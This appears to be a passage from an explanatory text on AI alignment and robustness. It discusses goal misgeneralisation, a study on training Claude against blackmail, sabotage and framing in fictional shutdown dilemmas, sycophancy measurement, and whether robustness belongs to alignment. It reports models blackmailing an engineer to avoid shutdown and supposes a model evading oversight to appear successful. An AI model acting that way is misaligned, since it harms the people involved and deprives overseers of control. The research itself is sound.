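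An agent that follows the wrong goal could do more damage than a bird classifier that follows the background, because the agent takes a series of competent actions towards that goal, while the classifier only produces a wrong label. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* applies this concern to language models. During training, the best way to appear successful is usually to behave well, so a model could learn to pursue the appearance of success. With more freedom and ability, it might find that evading oversight makes it look even more successful. This is an argument about future systems, and CoinRun shows only that the mechanism is possible.

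### Which alignment training carries over?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well training against bad behaviour carries over to new situations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and tested it on three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

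| Extra training data | Size | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

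In the advice conversations, unlike in the test, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and gave the best result for misaligned behaviour on a separate, broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas similar to the test's, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

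The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test.

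These results fit the pattern from classifiers. Training on examples that resemble the test can improve the test score without teaching the rule the developer intended, because several rules fit the same examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two models that received identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had previously trained on different documents about how they should behave.

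Kutasov and colleagues suggest that explanations help by teaching the principles behind good behaviour, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work. They tested a limited set of situations, and they do not expect these methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards in other parts of its training.

### When approval and accuracy diverge

Sycophancy can have two different causes, which call for different remedies. Suppose a user asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions and suggests an answer to each, getting 900 right and 100 wrong. A chatbot that always agrees is 90% accurate on average but 0% accurate when the user is wrong, so measuring worst-group accuracy reveals the problem.

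The effect of preference training depends on what raters choose in those 100 cases. If 90% choose the correct answer, agreement is only a spurious feature, and giving the 100 cases more weight will improve both accuracy and the fit to people's preferences. If 70% choose the agreeable answer instead, improving accuracy conflicts with fitting people's preferences.

| Chatbot | Accuracy when the user is mistaken | Matches raters who mostly choose correct answers | Matches raters who mostly choose agreement |
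|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 10% | 70% |
| Always correct | 100% | 90% | 30% |

In the last column, a better fit to the recorded choices means more wrong answers. Group-robust DPO would not help, because it would only fit those choices more closely. The developer needs different information, such as checked facts or choices from raters who have time to look up the answer.

Lamparth and colleagues measured a related form of sycophancy in eight language models. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Among 14,375 responses, those that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for the model and the prompt. When the models gave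 only a yes-or-no verdict, there was no reliable link with length.

A length penalty could therefore make a chatbot more sycophantic, although the penalty in the trivia experiment did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users. The Reddit measurement also relies on a contested label, because blame for a quarrel is partly a moral question. A response that sides with the post's author disagrees with a crowd but is not necessarily factually wrong. The trivia results also do not show that seeking approval lowers accuracy. Training on the reward model without a length penalty barely changed accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop.

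Comparisons of chatbots can hide a conflict between approval and accuracy. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of preference training and suggested that higher win rates may partly reflect style or brevity instead of factual accuracy, so they scored accuracy separately.

### Four combinations

A robust system, as the term is used here, keeps its accuracy across groups and foreseeable shifts. If a system counts as aligned as long as the people it affects accept its purpose, then it can be robust, aligned, both or neither.

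| | People accept its purpose | People reject its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | A tumour classifier that works equally well at every hospital | A face-matching system, equally accurate for everyone, that identifies peaceful protesters for arrest |
| Not robust | A tumour classifier that is much less accurate at a new hospital | A model that allocates extra medical care by predicted cost instead of need, and predicts cost badly for one group |

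Better training could move the second tumour classifier into the top row, but it would not make the face-matching system acceptable to the protesters. Closing that system's accuracy gaps would remove one objection, that some groups face more false matches than others, but it would also let the police identify more of the people they were looking for.

A chatbot can also please all its users and still be less accurate for some. Suppose two groups ask it medical questions in different languages. Its answers are 95% accurate in one language and 75% in the other, because it learned from far more text in the first. If the answers are equally polite and fluent, and neither group can check them, both may rate the chatbot nine out of ten. Only a test against medical facts would then reveal the 20-point gap in accuracy. Both groups would presumably object if they saw the test results, so their ratings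 are a poor record of what they want.

### Is robustness part of alignment?

The best argument for counting robustness as part of alignment is that people who rely on a system care about what it will do in use, not only about what it did in training. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. On the training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end can behave identically. They differ only in new levels, so a definition of alignment that ignores new situations would count both as aligned. Moya and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which can learn to pursue a stand-in for quality even when nobody has specified the wrong objective.

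On the opposing view, robustness means maintaining performance on a given task, whatever that task is. The face-matching system is robust in this sense, and making it more robust makes it more effective at something people reject. CoinRun also supports this view, because the agent could still avoid hazards after the levels changed, and that skill let it pursue the wrong goal effectively. If two groups want a website to treat the same comment differently, robustness cannot settle which label to prefer, because a model can apply either group's rule reliably.

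One of the two arguments is about whether a system's goal stays stable, and the other is about whether its skill does. Only the first kind of stability is part of alignment, because a system that stops doing what people want when conditions change has an alignment problem, while stable skill can serve a bad goal as well as a good one. Worst-group accuracy can measure either kind, depending on the labels. A low score in one group is evidence of misalignment if the labels record what people would want on reflection. But if they record only whether two photographs show the same person, even a perfect score in every group doesn't show whether anyone should be using the system.
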